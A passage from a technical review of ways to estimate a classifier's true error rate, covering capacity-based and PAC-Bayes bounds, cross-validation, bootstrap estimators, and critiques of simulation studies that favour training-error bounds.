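For 200 cases this gives R ≤ 0.215 with 10 support vectors and R ≤ 0.484 with 40. With many unrelated features, the number of support vectors can be much higher. If the feature vectors are at right angles to each other, every case is a support vector, no cases are left for a test set, and Vapnik's bound is 1. In 2005, Langford applied the compression bound to support vector machines on eight datasets and found that it did not work well.

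### Fitting random labels on purpose

Rademacher complexity and maximal discrepancy measure capacity on the sample itself, by testing how well the class can fit noise. Both lead to bounds of the form

R ≤ training error + capacity + 3 √( ln(2/delta) / (2n) ).

Rademacher complexity measures capacity by attaching a random sign to each case and finding the rule whose errors best match the signs. The capacity is 2/n times the sum of the signs on the cases that rule gets wrong, averaged over many draws of the signs.

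Maximal discrepancy is the largest difference between any rule's error rates on two random halves of the sample, averaged over many splits. Anguita, Ghio and Ridella (2010), in *Maximal Discrepancy for Support Vector Machines*, compute it through ordinary training. For each split, they flip the labels in one half and find the lowest training error e that any rule achieves on the altered sample. The largest difference for that split is 1 − 2e.

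An unrestricted linear classifier with 1,000 features fits the altered labels perfectly, so e is 0, the discrepancy is 1 and the bound is vacuous. These methods therefore need a restriction on the class, usually a limit on the length of w. For a γ fixed in advance and the scaling used above, the standard Rademacher bound is

R ≤ share of training cases with margin below γ + 2/(γ√n) + √( ln(1/delta) / (2n) ).

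If all 200 cases have a margin of at least 0.5, this gives 0.283 + 0.087 = 0.370, compared with 0.243 from Langford's bound when every margin is 0.5. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) compares newer versions of the two approaches for linear classifiers with several labels. Its PAC-Bayes bound applies to the learned rule rather than to randomly drawn rules. That bound is tighter than the other when the limit on the weights is moderate, and about equal when the limit is larger.

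Anguita, Ghio and Ridella tested maximal discrepancy on images of handwritten zeros and ones, with 784 features and at most 300 training images. They left out the last term of the bound, which the table adds for delta = 0.05:

| Training images | Bound without the last term | Last term | Full bound | Loss on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.325 | 0.911 | 1.236 | 0.130 |
| 100 | 0.175 | 0.407 | 0.582 | 0.061 |
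| 300 | 0.129 | 0.235 | 0.364 | 0.040 |

The loss runs from 0 to 1 and is at least one half for every mislabelled image, so the error rate can be up to twice the average loss. Even with 300 images, the full bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 0.73, although the classifier makes few mistakes on this task.

Maximal discrepancy depends on the true labels, unlike Rademacher complexity. Anguita, Ghio and colleagues compared the two on tiny artificial samples in *Maximal Discrepancy Vs. Rademacher Complexity for Error Estimation* and found that using the labels helps when they are easy to separate. With ten cases and a true error of zero, the bound without its last term was 0.286 for maximal discrepancy and 0.375 for Rademacher complexity. When the features carried no information and the true error was 0.5, Rademacher complexity gave the lower bound, 0.875 against 0.890.

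### An accurate rule that uniform bounds cannot certify

All these methods shrink the class in some way, but this does not always work. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed a linear classifier for which no restriction of the class gives a good bound.

Each case in the example has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2su, where s is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise consists of D independent normal features, each with variance 32/D. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, so the signal weights become 2nu and the noise weights become the sum of each case's label times its noise over the n training cases.

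With n = 200 and D = 100,000, the signal moves a new case's score by 4 in the right direction. The noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D) = 1.43, so R is about 0.003. A training case's score is about 36 in the right direction, because the noise weights contain that case's own noise, which adds another 32.

If we reverse the noise in every training case but keep the signal and the labels, the scores become about 4 − 32 = −28, so the rule mislabels all 200 cases. But the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero.

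A uniform bound may ignore a set of unlucky samples with total probability delta. For every other sample, it must limit the gap between the error on that sample and R for all rules in the class. The bound fails even if we shrink the class to the rules that training returns on those other samples. The failure comes from pairs of samples in which one produces a rule with R of about 0.003 and the other gives that rule an error of 1. To avoid it, the bound would have to ignore one sample from every such pair, which takes a delta of at least one half. If delta is smaller, at least one pair remains, so the uniform bound on the gap is at least 0.997.

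The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions. In the example, the observed error on the reversed sample is far above R, which would not matter for an upper bound on R alone. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques bound both directions, and they show that the problem extends to PAC-Bayes bounds. Langford's bound fails here because the normalised margins are only about 0.075, which makes the bound for drawn rules 0.58. Nagarajan and Kolter also note that uniform convergence may still work when training includes an explicit penalty on the weights.

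Five-fold cross-validation works well in this example. The tested rules each train on 160 of the 200 cases and have an average error of about 0.006, so cross-validation would typically find about one error in 200 predictions. With one error, Hölder's inequality guarantees that R̄ ≤ 0.199 for the five tested rules.

Nagarajan and Kolter also trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, updating the weights after every image. As the number of training images, n, grew, the test error fell roughly in proportion to n^−0.43, but the penalties in two published bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. This happened because the penalties depend on the size of the weights, which increased with n. The penalties scaled better with n when each update used more images.

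### Can any bound be tight with this many features?

The failure might be specific to uniform convergence, so *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) considers every formula that estimates R from the training cases and the learned rule. It proves that if n is at most h/2, no such formula is reliably within about 1/8 of R for every procedure and every population that some rule in the class labels perfectly. With 1,000 features and 200 cases, h/2 is about 500, so the theorem applies. Any such formula then fails for at least 49 per cent of the combinations of procedure and population.

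The earlier bound, which gave 0.243, is still valid for every population, and it is useful when the margins are large. The theorem means that for many other populations the bound must be far above R, as it is in Nagarajan and Kolter's example.

A formula can do better if it also takes the procedure into account. For example, if a procedure ignores the data and always returns the same rule, the training error is a very accurate estimate of R. But Gastpar and colleagues found that these formulas have a limit too. Their example uses parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones in some subset of binary features is odd or even. Two different parity functions give different outputs for half of all inputs.

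Suppose a procedure favours some of these functions and learns them well from n cases. If there are more features than cases, a sample labelled by some other parity function can fit one of the favoured functions perfectly. The procedure then returns the favoured function, whose R is 0 if it produced the labels and 0.5 if it didn't. Nothing in the sample distinguishes the two situations, so any single estimate of R is off by at least 0.25 in one of them. This limit also applies to cross-validation, because it uses only the sample and the procedure. Tight estimates of R for the final rule therefore need an assumption about the population, at least for procedures that learn this well.

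The complexity measures used in bounds can rank models in the wrong order. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* cites a 2020 study by Jiang and colleagues in which many of these measures were negatively correlated with performance on new cases.

### Cross-validation when d grows with n

Even with 1,000 features, the five-fold guarantee for R̄ adds only 0.194 to the estimate. But the tested rules can be much worse than the final rule because, as we saw for logistic regression, they are trained with k/(k − 1) times as many features per case as the final rule.

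Removing a fold can leave unpenalised logistic regression without a finite solution, because a hyperplane is more likely to separate the labels of a smaller training set. Cover's formula gives the probability of separation for coin-flip labels. With 90 features and 200 cases, a finite solution exists in about 90 per cent of samples. Five-fold cross-validation trains on only 160 of those cases, which reduces this to about 4 per cent.

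Leave-one-out cross-validation barely changes the number of features per case. Park and Lee cite a 2021 result by Patil and colleagues for linear regression in which d grows in proportion to n. The leave-one-out estimate converges to the squared error of the fitted rule for both least squares and ridge regression. This is compatible with the earlier finding that cross-validation does not track the quality of the particular fitted rule, because the estimate and the error approach the same value as n grows, but their small deviations from that value need not be related.

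### Leave-one-out from a single fit

Leave-one-out normally takes n training runs, but for ridge regression one run is enough when the penalty is fixed. Logistic regression has no such exact formula, but we can approximate each leave-one-out fit by starting from the full fit and taking one step of Newton's method. Park and Lee use this approximation to build confidence intervals. Without a penalty, the adjusted score of case i is

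full-fit score + hᵢqᵢ/(1 − vᵢhᵢ),

where qᵢ is the predicted probability of a +1 label minus 1 if the label is +1 and minus 0 otherwise, vᵢ is the predicted probability times one minus itself, and hᵢ measures how strongly the case influences its own score. The average of vᵢhᵢ is (d + 1)/n, or about 0.2 for 40 features and 200 cases.

Suppose the fit gives a +1 case a probability of 0.80 of being +1. Its score is 1.386, q is −0.20 and v is 0.16. If vh is 0.2, then h is 1.25 and the adjusted score is 1.386 − 0.25/0.8 = 1.074, which corresponds to a probability of 0.745. The log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, rises from 0.223 to 0.294. The estimate is the average of the adjusted losses over all cases.

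The interval also has to allow for errors that the cases share because they come from the same fit. Park and Lee tested a related single-fit method for unpenalised logistic regression with normally distributed features. In simulations with 351 features and 1,000 cases, nominal 95 per cent intervals for the log loss had 96.0 per cent coverage with this allowance and 75.0 per cent without it. The method can fail for other feature distributions, and it requires fewer features than cases.

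For fits with a ridge penalty, the leave-one-out interval had coverage between 94.8 and 96.1 per cent in repeated samples from two medical datasets. The samples from one dataset had 18 features and 170 to 1,700 patients, and those from the other had 6 features and 100 to 400 patients. Fitting the model and computing the interval took less than a thousandth of a second.

Those tests all had far fewer features than cases. Park and Lee also prove that the ridge interval is valid in large samples for any number of features, but under conditions that exclude many studies. The length of the feature vector must stay bounded as features are added. A thousand standardised features give a vector of length about 32. Dividing each feature by 32 brings the length down to about 1, but the same penalty then restrains the original weights about 1,000 times as strongly, so the theorem in effect covers heavily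 penalised fits.

The share of +1 labels must also stay away from one half. If the labels are balanced and the features carry no information, the best rule gives every case a probability of 0.5, so every case has the same log loss and the normal approximation behind the interval fails. The result for any d therefore does not cover a study with equal numbers of patients and controls. It also applies only to log loss. Counting the adjusted scores that have the wrong sign would approximate the leave-one-out error rate, but the theorem gives no interval for R.

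## Which approach comes closer to the true error in experiments?

In a simulation, researchers know the population, so they can measure a trained rule's R on thousands of fresh cases and compare it with any estimate. They usually score an estimate by its bias (its average difference from R) and by how much that difference varies between samples. The root-mean-square error combines the two as √(bias² + variance), so a biased estimate can have a lower error than an unbiased one. For example, an estimate with bias 0.05 and standard deviation 0.08 has a root-mean-square error of 0.094, compared with 0.100 for an unbiased estimate with standard deviation 0.10.

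Coverage and slack measure how good an upper bound is. Low slack can be misleading, because a bound is also low when the estimate used to compute it is too low.

### The early comparisons

Kearns, Mansour, Ng and Ron published an influential early comparison in 1997, *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*. They studied how well each method chooses the complexity of a rule, rather than how well it estimates R. One method minimised the training error plus a version of Vapnik's penalty, and another minimised the error on a held-out part of the sample. Neither was better on every problem, even when the penalty was multiplied by a constant. They also proved that every penalty-based method does badly on at least one of two kinds of problem, while held-out selection does well on both. A penalty formula uses only the training error and complexity of each class, and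 these can be the same for two problems with different R.

A method can choose well even when its error estimates are poor, because if a penalty is 0.3 too large for every class, the classes still come out in the right order. In 2012 Anguita, Ghio, Oneto and Ridella, of the Genoa group whose maximal discrepancy bound appeared in the previous section, reported that bounds computed from the training data could choose the settings of a support vector machine better than cross-validation or the bootstrap when cases were few and features many, as in studies of gene activity. Such bounds were much weaker as estimates of the error. In the group's experiment with handwritten digits, the full bounds were far above the loss on test images.

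In *Is Cross-Validation Valid for Small-Sample Microarray Classification?* (2004), Braga-Neto and Dougherty used simulated data and breast-cancer data to compare training error, cross-validation and the bootstrap for linear discriminants, nearest neighbours and decision trees. Cross-validation had much less bias than training error, but it varied so much in small samples that they considered individual estimates unreliable. The bootstrap varied less than cross-validation but was often more biased.

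### Smoother estimates for small samples

Averaging over many more training sets can reduce the variance. In *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, Efron and Tibshirani (1997) draw n cases from the sample with replacement, train a rule on them, and test it only on cases outside the draw. They repeat this 50 times and average the results. A draw from 200 cases contains about 127 different ones. Because no rule is tested on a case that helped train it, the method avoids the duplicates that probably spoiled the bootstrap in Roth's audit.

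In all 24 of their simulation experiments, this leave-one-out bootstrap had a lower standard deviation than leave-one-out cross-validation. The median ratio of the two standard deviations was 0.79, roughly the reduction that 60 per cent more cases would give. But the bootstrap estimates were typically 7 per cent higher, because each rule was trained on fewer distinct cases.

Efron's .632 estimator, from 1983, offsets this upward bias with the downward bias of the training error:

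0.368 × training error + 0.632 × bootstrap error.

If the bootstrap error in the running example is 0.23, the estimate is 0.219. The formula fails for procedures that memorise their training cases. With coin-flip labels, one-nearest-neighbour classification has a training error of 0 and a bootstrap error of 0.5, so the estimate is 0.316 although R is 0.5.

The .632+ estimator therefore gives the bootstrap error more weight when overfitting is severe. It starts from the no-information error, which is what the rule's error would be if the labels had nothing to do with the features. If a share p of the labels and a share q of the predictions are +1, this is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. Then

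overfitting = (bootstrap error − training error) / (no-information error − training error),

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368 × overfitting),

estimate = (1 − w) × training error + w × bootstrap error.

In the running example, a no-information error of 0.5 gives overfitting of 0.1, a w of 0.656 and an estimate of 0.220. For nearest neighbours with coin-flip labels, w is 1 and the estimate is the correct 0.5. The estimate is also correct, at 0.18, for the earlier population where each label is +1 with probability 0.9, while Burman's correction gave 0.144.

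In a simulation with 20 cases and two features, the root-mean-square error of the .632+ estimate was about 80 per cent of that of leave-one-out cross-validation, both for a linear discriminant and for nearest neighbours. Efron and Tibshirani call this fairly typical of their 24 experiments. The gain over five- or ten-fold cross-validation may be different. Efron and Tibshirani also note that none of the estimates follows the true error R closely from sample to sample, a limitation that Bates and colleagues later analysed.

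Bolstered resubstitution smooths the training error and needs no retraining. It spreads each training case over a small region and measures the share of that region where the rule gives the wrong label. If the rule is linear and the spread is normal with standard deviation σ, a case that lies σ from the boundary counts as 0.16 of an error on the correct side and 0.84 on the wrong side. The estimate is optimistic if σ is too small and pessimistic if it is too large. The usual choice of σ depends on the average distance between a case and its nearest neighbour with the same label.

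Ghane and Braga-Neto compared bolstering with ten-fold cross-validation and a bootstrap on simulated samples of 20 to 100 cases, in which six of the ten features carried information. They trained four types of classifier on 200 samples each and measured the true errors on 5,000 fresh cases. Plain training error was far too low in the smallest samples, while cross-validation was slightly too high and varied a lot. Bolstering removed much of the bias and varied less than cross-validation or the bootstrap. It had the lowest root-mean-square error for linear and nonlinear support vector machines and for decision trees, but not for three-nearest-neighbours, where too much bias remained.

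The best estimator overall was a variant that multiplies each case's partial error by the share of labels, among the case and its two nearest neighbours, that differ from the rule's prediction. It may not do as well on other populations. In the population where each label is +1 with probability 0.9, a rule that always predicts +1 has R equal to 0.10, and its training error also averages 0.10. Each −1 case has a partial error of 1, but on average only 40 per cent of the labels of the case and its two neighbours are −1, so the variant's estimate averages 0.04.

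### Training accuracy in a dementia challenge

The main argument for using training error in brain imaging is that hidden subgroups can push the cross-validation estimate above the true error. In their 2019 simulations of hidden clusters, Górriz and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on samples of 100 to 500 cases, fifty times for each size. As expected, training error was lower than the ten-fold and leave-one-out estimates, but it varied less. They concluded that training error was the better choice when subgroups have this effect.

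However, their "true error" came from a classifier trained on the whole population, which favours the training error. Suppose the best line has an error of 0.19, and lines trained on 100 cases have an average R of 0.23 and an average training error of 0.15. Ten-fold cross-validation then gives about 0.234. Training error is slightly closer to the best line's 0.19, since it is off by 0.040 and cross-validation by 0.044. But people would actually use the lines trained on 100 cases, and training error differs from their average R by 0.08, while cross-validation differs by 0.004.

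They also used data from a public challenge to sort people into four groups: healthy, stable mild impairment, impairment that later became Alzheimer's disease, and Alzheimer's disease. The training set had 240 people, 60 from each group, with 429 measurements per person. They selected measurements by significance tests, condensed them into one to 20 scores with partial least squares, and trained linear support vector machines. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

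| Measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training accuracy, averaged over the numbers of scores | 57.8% |
| Ten-fold cross-validation, averaged in the same way | 51.1% |
| Test set of 160 people | 58.1% |

The training accuracy is almost equal to the test accuracy, but the test set is too small to show which estimate is closer to the true error. The classifier labelled 93 of the 160 people correctly, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 50.5 to 65.7 per cent for its accuracy. The cross-validation estimate also lies within this interval.

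The test figure also comes from one of ten submissions, while the other two figures are averages over 20 settings. If ten classifiers each had a true accuracy of 53 per cent and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 59 per cent on 160 people. Submissions from one team agree on many cases, so choosing the best would have a smaller effect here, but it could explain part of the gap.

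Górriz and colleagues add that the median accuracy across folds was below the test accuracy for 16 of the 20 numbers of scores tested. Those 20 comparisons used the same people, so they are far from independent. With more than about ten scores, training accuracy became too optimistic even in this dataset. The comparison also uses the raw training accuracy, so it doesn't test the 2019 upper bound, whose proof has the gap described earlier.

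### False alarms when there is nothing to find

In their 2024 experiments, Gorriz and colleagues measured how often each method finds an effect that does not exist. They drew two groups from the same normal distribution and tried to tell them apart with a linear support vector machine, using samples of 20 to 500 cases with one to six features. For ten-fold cross-validation they used a permutation test, which involves shuffling the labels, repeating the cross-validation, and recording how often the shuffled error is no higher than the original. A share below 0.05 counts as an effect.

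They report that this test produced false positives more often than the nominal 5 per cent, even when they drew a fresh sample for each trial. Their own method, Cross Upper Bounding Validation, adds a PAC-Bayes penalty to the cross-validated error, and its false-positive rate stayed below 5 per cent.

The result for cross-validation is surprising, because a correct permutation test cannot have this problem. If the labels are unrelated to the features, the original labelling is equivalent to another random shuffle. Its error is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled errors, apart from ties, however small the sample or uneven the folds. Gorriz and colleagues point out that the shuffled errors from a single sample can centre on a value other than 0.5. The test remains valid because, when there is no effect, the original error tends towards the same value.

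An error in their formula explains some of the excess. The p-value should be (b + 1)/(M + 1), where M is the number of shuffles and b is the number that do at least as well as the original, but they leave out the 1 in the numerator. With 100 shuffles, the test then counts six of the 101 possible ranks as significant instead of five, which raises the false-alarm rate from 5.0 to 5.9 per cent. A rate measured on 100 samples also has a standard error of about two percentage points. An excess much larger than these two effects can explain would point to another difference between their procedure and a standard permutation test.

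Other experiments in the paper repeated the analysis on a single sample with new random folds. These repeats can't measure a false-alarm rate, because if the sample happens to contain a chance pattern, most repeats will detect it, and otherwise most won't.

Cross Upper Bounding Validation predictably gives fewer false alarms, because it applies a stricter cut-off to the same cross-validated error. When the divergence term D is close to zero, coin-flip guesses would pass about 5 per cent of the time at any sample size, including the 200 cases in the earlier calculation. With D = 2, they would pass about once in 2,000 trials. A fair comparison of how well the two methods detect real effects would require equal false-alarm rates.

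Gorriz and colleagues shuffled the labels on 400 brain scans and still found a difference between the groups of about 0.1 standard deviations. Chance alone produces differences of this size, because the difference in means on one feature between two random groups of 200 people has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations. Gorriz and colleagues instead took the difference as a hidden effect that spoils the test.

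They also tried the nested cross-validation of Bates and colleagues. Its intervals covered the true error more often than ordinary intervals did, but they varied in width and were very conservative in small samples. On average, the worst-case accuracy from their own method was close to the lower end of the nested interval.

### The 2026 simulations

Gorriz compares upper bounds based on training error with those based on five-fold cross-validation. In the main experiment, each case has two features. The cases with each label form two clusters, a large one containing 60 per cent of that label's cases and a smaller one nearer the boundary. The classifier is trained by logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights. For each sample size, Gorriz drew 60 samples, used 30 to calibrate some of the bounds and evaluated all of them on the other 30. The average true error was 0.229 with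 50 cases and 0.220 with 5,000.

| Mean upper bound | Training error, n = 50 | Five-fold, n = 50 | Training error, n = 5,000 | Five-fold, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.381 | 0.395 | 0.239 | 0.239 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.389 | 0.406 | 0.236 | 0.237 |
| Calibrated | 0.383 | 0.401 | 0.241 | 0.240 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.600 | 0.994 | 0.264 | 0.319 |
| Hölder | – | 0.609 | – | 0.261 |
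| Uniform | 1.000 | – | 0.441 | – |

The empirical Bernstein bound replaces Hoeffding's worst-case variance with the observed variance of the errors. The calibrated bound uses the average and the spread of the gap between observed and true error in the calibration samples, so a researcher with a single sample could not compute it. The Hölder bound is the finite-sample guarantee for the tested rules described earlier.

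The next table shows mean bounds for 200 cases on five problems of increasing difficulty. In the last three, clusters with alternating labels form a ring, so no straight line can separate the classes well.

| Problem | True error | Hoeffding, training | Hoeffding, five-fold | PAC-Bayes, training | Hölder, five-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two distant clusters | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.203 | 0.194 |
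| Four clusters, linear trend | 0.140 | 0.212 | 0.217 | 0.327 | 0.324 |
| Ring of four | 0.362 | 0.435 | 0.452 | 0.560 | 0.559 |
| Ring of six | 0.383 | 0.481 | 0.505 | 0.620 | 0.612 |
| Ring of ten | 0.501 | 0.555 | 0.593 | 0.677 | 0.700 |

In the main experiment, the uniform bound was 1 for up to 200 cases, 0.827 for 500 and 0.669 for 1,000. The smallest tested size at which it fell below 0.5, certifying that the classifier does better than chance, was 5,000. These high values are due more to the constants, which Gorriz takes from 1971, than to capacity bounds in general. Vapnik's later form with the exact count of dichotomies would fall below 0.5 for the same classifier with about 220 cases, and would be about 0.288 for 5,000.

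Coverage was mostly close to or above the nominal 95 per cent. The exceptions were the empirical Bernstein bound with five folds at 1,000 cases, which held in 28 of 30 samples, and the calibrated bound at 2,000 cases, which held in 26 for training error and 27 for five folds. Thirty samples are too few to check a 95 per cent guarantee. A bound that holds in all 30 could still have a true coverage of 89 per cent, and one that holds in 27 could have a true coverage anywhere from 74 to 97 per cent.

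### Where the lower slack comes from

Gorriz observes that with few cases, bounds based on training error have less slack than those based on cross-validation. With 50 cases, the slack of the Hoeffding bound averaged 0.152 for training error and 0.165 for five-fold cross-validation.

Both bounds add the same penalty, √(ln 20/100) = 0.173. Subtracting it from the mean bounds gives an average training error of 0.208, which is 0.021 below the true error, and an average five-fold estimate of 0.222, which is 0.008 below. Subtracting these shortfalls from 0.173 gives exactly the two slacks. The training-error bound is lower because the training error underestimates the true error by more.

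Gorriz compares the five-fold bound with R̄, the mean error of the five tested rules. The five-fold estimate is unbiased for R̄, so the bound's expected slack equals the penalty, whether or not the population has subgroups. The five-fold shortfall of 0.008 is therefore due to chance, and an error of that size is unremarkable with 30 samples of 50 cases. The expected slack of the training-error bound, by contrast, is the penalty minus the expected optimism.

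Subtracting the penalty in the same way shows which estimate was closer, on average, to the error of the final rule:

| Problem | Training error | Five-fold estimate | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, 50 cases | 0.208 | 0.222 | 0.229 |
| Four clusters, 200 cases | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.140 |
| Ring of four, 200 cases | 0.348 | 0.365 | 0.362 |
| Ring of six, 200 cases | 0.394 | 0.418 | 0.383 |
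| Ring of ten, 200 cases | 0.468 | 0.506 | 0.501 |

Cross-validation was closer to the true error in four of the five problems. The training error was closer on the ring of six, but it was unusually high there, nearly two standard errors above the true error, possibly by chance.

On the ring of ten, a straight line can do no better than guessing. The training-error bound has its lowest slack there, 0.054 compared with 0.093 for five-fold cross-validation, because the training error is 0.033 below the true error.

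With only two features, the Hoeffding penalty is large enough to offset the optimism of the training error, but more features would change that. For a linear discriminant trained on 200 cases with ten features unrelated to the labels, a normal approximation gives an average training error of about 0.41. Adding the penalty of 0.087 gives about 0.50, which is the true error, so the nominal 95 per cent bound would fail in roughly half of all samples. The same approximation gives 0.465 for two features, close to the 0.468 in the simulation.

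### Bounds with a proof behind them

Gorriz says that a stronger treatment should derive bounds for the trained classifier, which Hoeffding's inequality does not cover. The simulations already include some such bounds. The PAC-Bayes bound on training error covers randomly drawn rules, if we ignore that the same cases also set the scale of the features. The Hölder bound covers the five tested rules.

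These two bounds are almost equal. With 50 cases they are 0.600 and 0.609, and with 5,000 they are 0.264 and 0.261. At 200 cases they differ by less than 0.01 on four of the five problems. They happen to be close because the experiments use two features and five folds. Each extra weight adds about 3.2 to the divergence in this PAC-Bayes bound, whereas the Hölder margin depends on the number of folds, not the number of features.

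With 50 cases, the PAC-Bayes bound for five folds is 0.994, which makes cross-validation look much worse than it is. A held-out test doesn't need a complexity penalty, but the bound applies one to each fold as if the held-out cases had trained the rule, and calculates it over only ten cases.

The number of features mattered on real brain scans. Gorriz also trained a classifier on all eight features of the 282 scans described earlier and tested it on another 94 people. The training error was 0.277, the five-fold estimate 0.294 and the test error 0.287. Both estimates differ from the test error by much less than its standard error of 0.047, so this result does not show which is better.

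The proved bounds do differ. The PAC-Bayes bound based on training error was 0.530, too high to show that the classifier beats chance, and the uniform bound was 1. The Hölder margin for 282 cases and five folds is 0.163, which gives R̄ ≤ 0.457. Like the earlier bound for these scans, this calculation treats the learned features as fixed.

Gorriz also shuffled the diagnoses and trained classifiers on one feature at a time. Their average Hoeffding bounds were 0.553 to 0.557. Subtracting the penalty of 0.073 gives a training error of about 0.48. The true error is 0.5, so the training error is slightly optimistic even with a single feature.

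### Do folds lose small subgroups?

Gorriz does not recommend replacing cross-validation with training error in general. The paper argues that a lower bound is meaningful only if its coverage is adequate, and that coverage was mostly adequate in these simulations. It attributes the advantage in small samples to cross-validation's use of folds. The four fifths of cases used to train each rule may include very few members of a small subgroup, so the rules differ more between folds and the cross-validated error becomes less certain.

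The paper's results give this explanation limited support. On the ring of six, the tested rules had an average true error of 0.402, compared with 0.383 for the final rule, so training on 160 cases instead of 200 did raise the error. In the main experiment with 50 cases, though, the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.230 and 0.229. Each stratified fold of ten cases contains five with each label, and the smaller cluster of each label has about ten members. A fold can therefore remove at most about half of a small cluster, and it usually removes about a fifth.

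More clusters did not always make the problem harder. When Gorriz added clusters but kept a linear trend, the true error at 200 cases was 0.108 with two clusters, 0.221 with four and about 0.20 with six to ten.

The calibrated bound is a better test of the explanation because it corrects for average optimism and depends on how much the gap varies. With 50 cases, its slack was 0.154 for training error and 0.170 for five-fold cross-validation, which correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.063 and 0.069. Training error may therefore vary less, as in the experiments on bolstering. But a standard deviation estimated from 30 calibration samples is uncertain by about 13 per cent, more than the difference between these two.

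A decisive experiment would compare both methods against the same target, the R of the final rule, and report the bias and standard deviation of each estimate separately. It would include populations with and without small subgroups, and vary the number of useless features. It would also compare random folds with folds that each contain the same proportion of every subgroup, which is possible in a simulation because the subgroups are known. With about 2,000 samples per setting, it would measure coverage to within half a percentage point and standard deviations to within 2 per cent.

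If the folds are the problem, the standard deviation of cross-validation should rise when small subgroups are present and fall again when the folds are balanced. If optimism is the reason, the training-error bound should keep its lower slack even without subgroups, and that slack should shrink further as useless features are added, until the bound's coverage drops below 95 per cent.

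## What goes wrong when choices reuse the data or cases are not independent?

The guarantees so far assume that the analyst fixed the class of rules and the learning procedure before looking at the data, and that the cases are independent draws from one population. Analysts often break the first assumption by trying several classifiers or building features from the labelled cases. They break the second when they measure the same person several times or use the classifier somewhere new.

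### Choosing the class as well as the rule

A uniform bound accounts for choosing a rule within its class, but not for choosing the class. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line, a quadratic boundary and a cubic boundary to the 200 cases and reports the lowest of the three bounds. Each bound fails in at most 5 per cent of samples, but the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 15 per cent. Picking the lowest bound is also risky because a training error that is low by chance makes a bound more likely both to be the lowest and to fail.

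Vapnik's structural risk minimisation solves this by dividing delta among the classes. Before seeing the data, the analyst lists the classes from simple to complex, each containing the one before. Class j gets its own allowed failure probability, deltaⱼ, and these add up to delta. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − delta, every rule in every class satisfies

R ≤ training error + √( (ln Sⱼ(2n) + ln(4/deltaⱼ)) / n ),

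where Sⱼ is the growth function of class j. The method returns the rule with the lowest bound. Here is the calculation for some invented training errors, with delta = 0.05 divided equally:

| Boundary | Training error | Correction if it were the only class | Correction with delta divided by three | Bound on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.20 | 0.286 | 0.295 | 0.495 |
| Quadratic | 0.14 | 0.389 | 0.396 | 0.536 |
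| Cubic | 0.11 | 0.480 | 0.486 | 0.596 |

Comparing three classes raises the correction by less than 0.01, because it adds only ln 3, or about 1.1, to a numerator of at least 16. The analyst could instead apply the cubic bound to all three classes, since every straight line is a special case of a cubic boundary, but then even the line would have a correction of 0.480. For an infinite list of classes, the analyst can set deltaⱼ = delta/(j(j + 1)), because these shares add up to delta.

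All three bounds hold at once, so the analyst may choose the class in any way, including by cross-validation. Dividing delta in the same way also works for a list of kernels or feature sets, as long as the analyst wrote the list before seeing the data. Gorriz, who proposes ranking feature sets by their upper bounds, warns that reporting the smallest bound without such a correction can invalidate the guarantee.

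Structural risk minimisation is much faster than cross-validation because it trains only once per class. But according to Klęsk's *A Relationship Between Cross-Validation and Vapnik Bounds on Generalization of Learning Machines*, it usually picks too simple a class because the penalty overestimates how many dichotomies matter. In the table, the method would choose the quadratic boundary only if its training error were below 0.10, so it would miss a genuine improvement from 0.20 to 0.14.

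Klęsk also limits how far the cross-validation estimate can lie from Vapnik's bound, so that an analyst could predict the estimate without running cross-validation. For 100 rules, five folds and 200 cases, the estimate is at most 0.38 above the bound and at most 0.73 below it, each with a probability of about 89 per cent. That range is 1.11 wide, while error rates only run from 0 to 1, so at this sample size the limits can't predict which class cross-validation would choose.

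### The winner's score is too good

Cross-validation is a fair test of a procedure chosen in advance. But if we use it to choose the procedure with the lowest estimated error, that estimate is too low, for the same reason that training error is too low when we pick the best of many rules.

Suppose the labels are coin flips and M classifiers guess independently of one another. Each cross-validated error rate is roughly normal, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1/(2√n). The lowest of them averages:

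| Useless classifiers tried | 50 cases | 200 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Real candidates make many of the same mistakes, so trying 100 of them usually has a smaller effect than in the table. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, were concerned that researchers try many methods and, under pressure to publish, present only the most favourable result. To measure the resulting bias on real gene-activity data, they cross-validated 124 classifier variants on the original data and on randomly permuted versions.

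If the analyst listed the M candidate procedures in advance, we can correct for the choice by dividing delta again, this time by M. The five-fold guarantee from Hölder's inequality then holds for all M procedures at once, with a margin of √( k(ln M + ln(1/delta)) / (2n) ). For 200 cases, the margin rises from 0.194 for one procedure to 0.308 for the best of 100.

Nested cross-validation avoids this cost by treating the choice as part of training. Suppose the analyst wants to choose among 20 penalty settings for a linear classifier:

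1. Divide the 200 cases into five outer folds and set one of them aside.
2. Run four-fold cross-validation on the other 160 cases for each of the 20 settings, and pick the setting with the lowest error.
3. Train a rule with that setting on all 160 cases, and count its errors on the 40 cases set aside.
4. Repeat for the other four outer folds, and divide the total number of errors by 200.
5. To get the rule for actual use, choose a setting by cross-validation on all 200 cases, then train on all of them with that setting.

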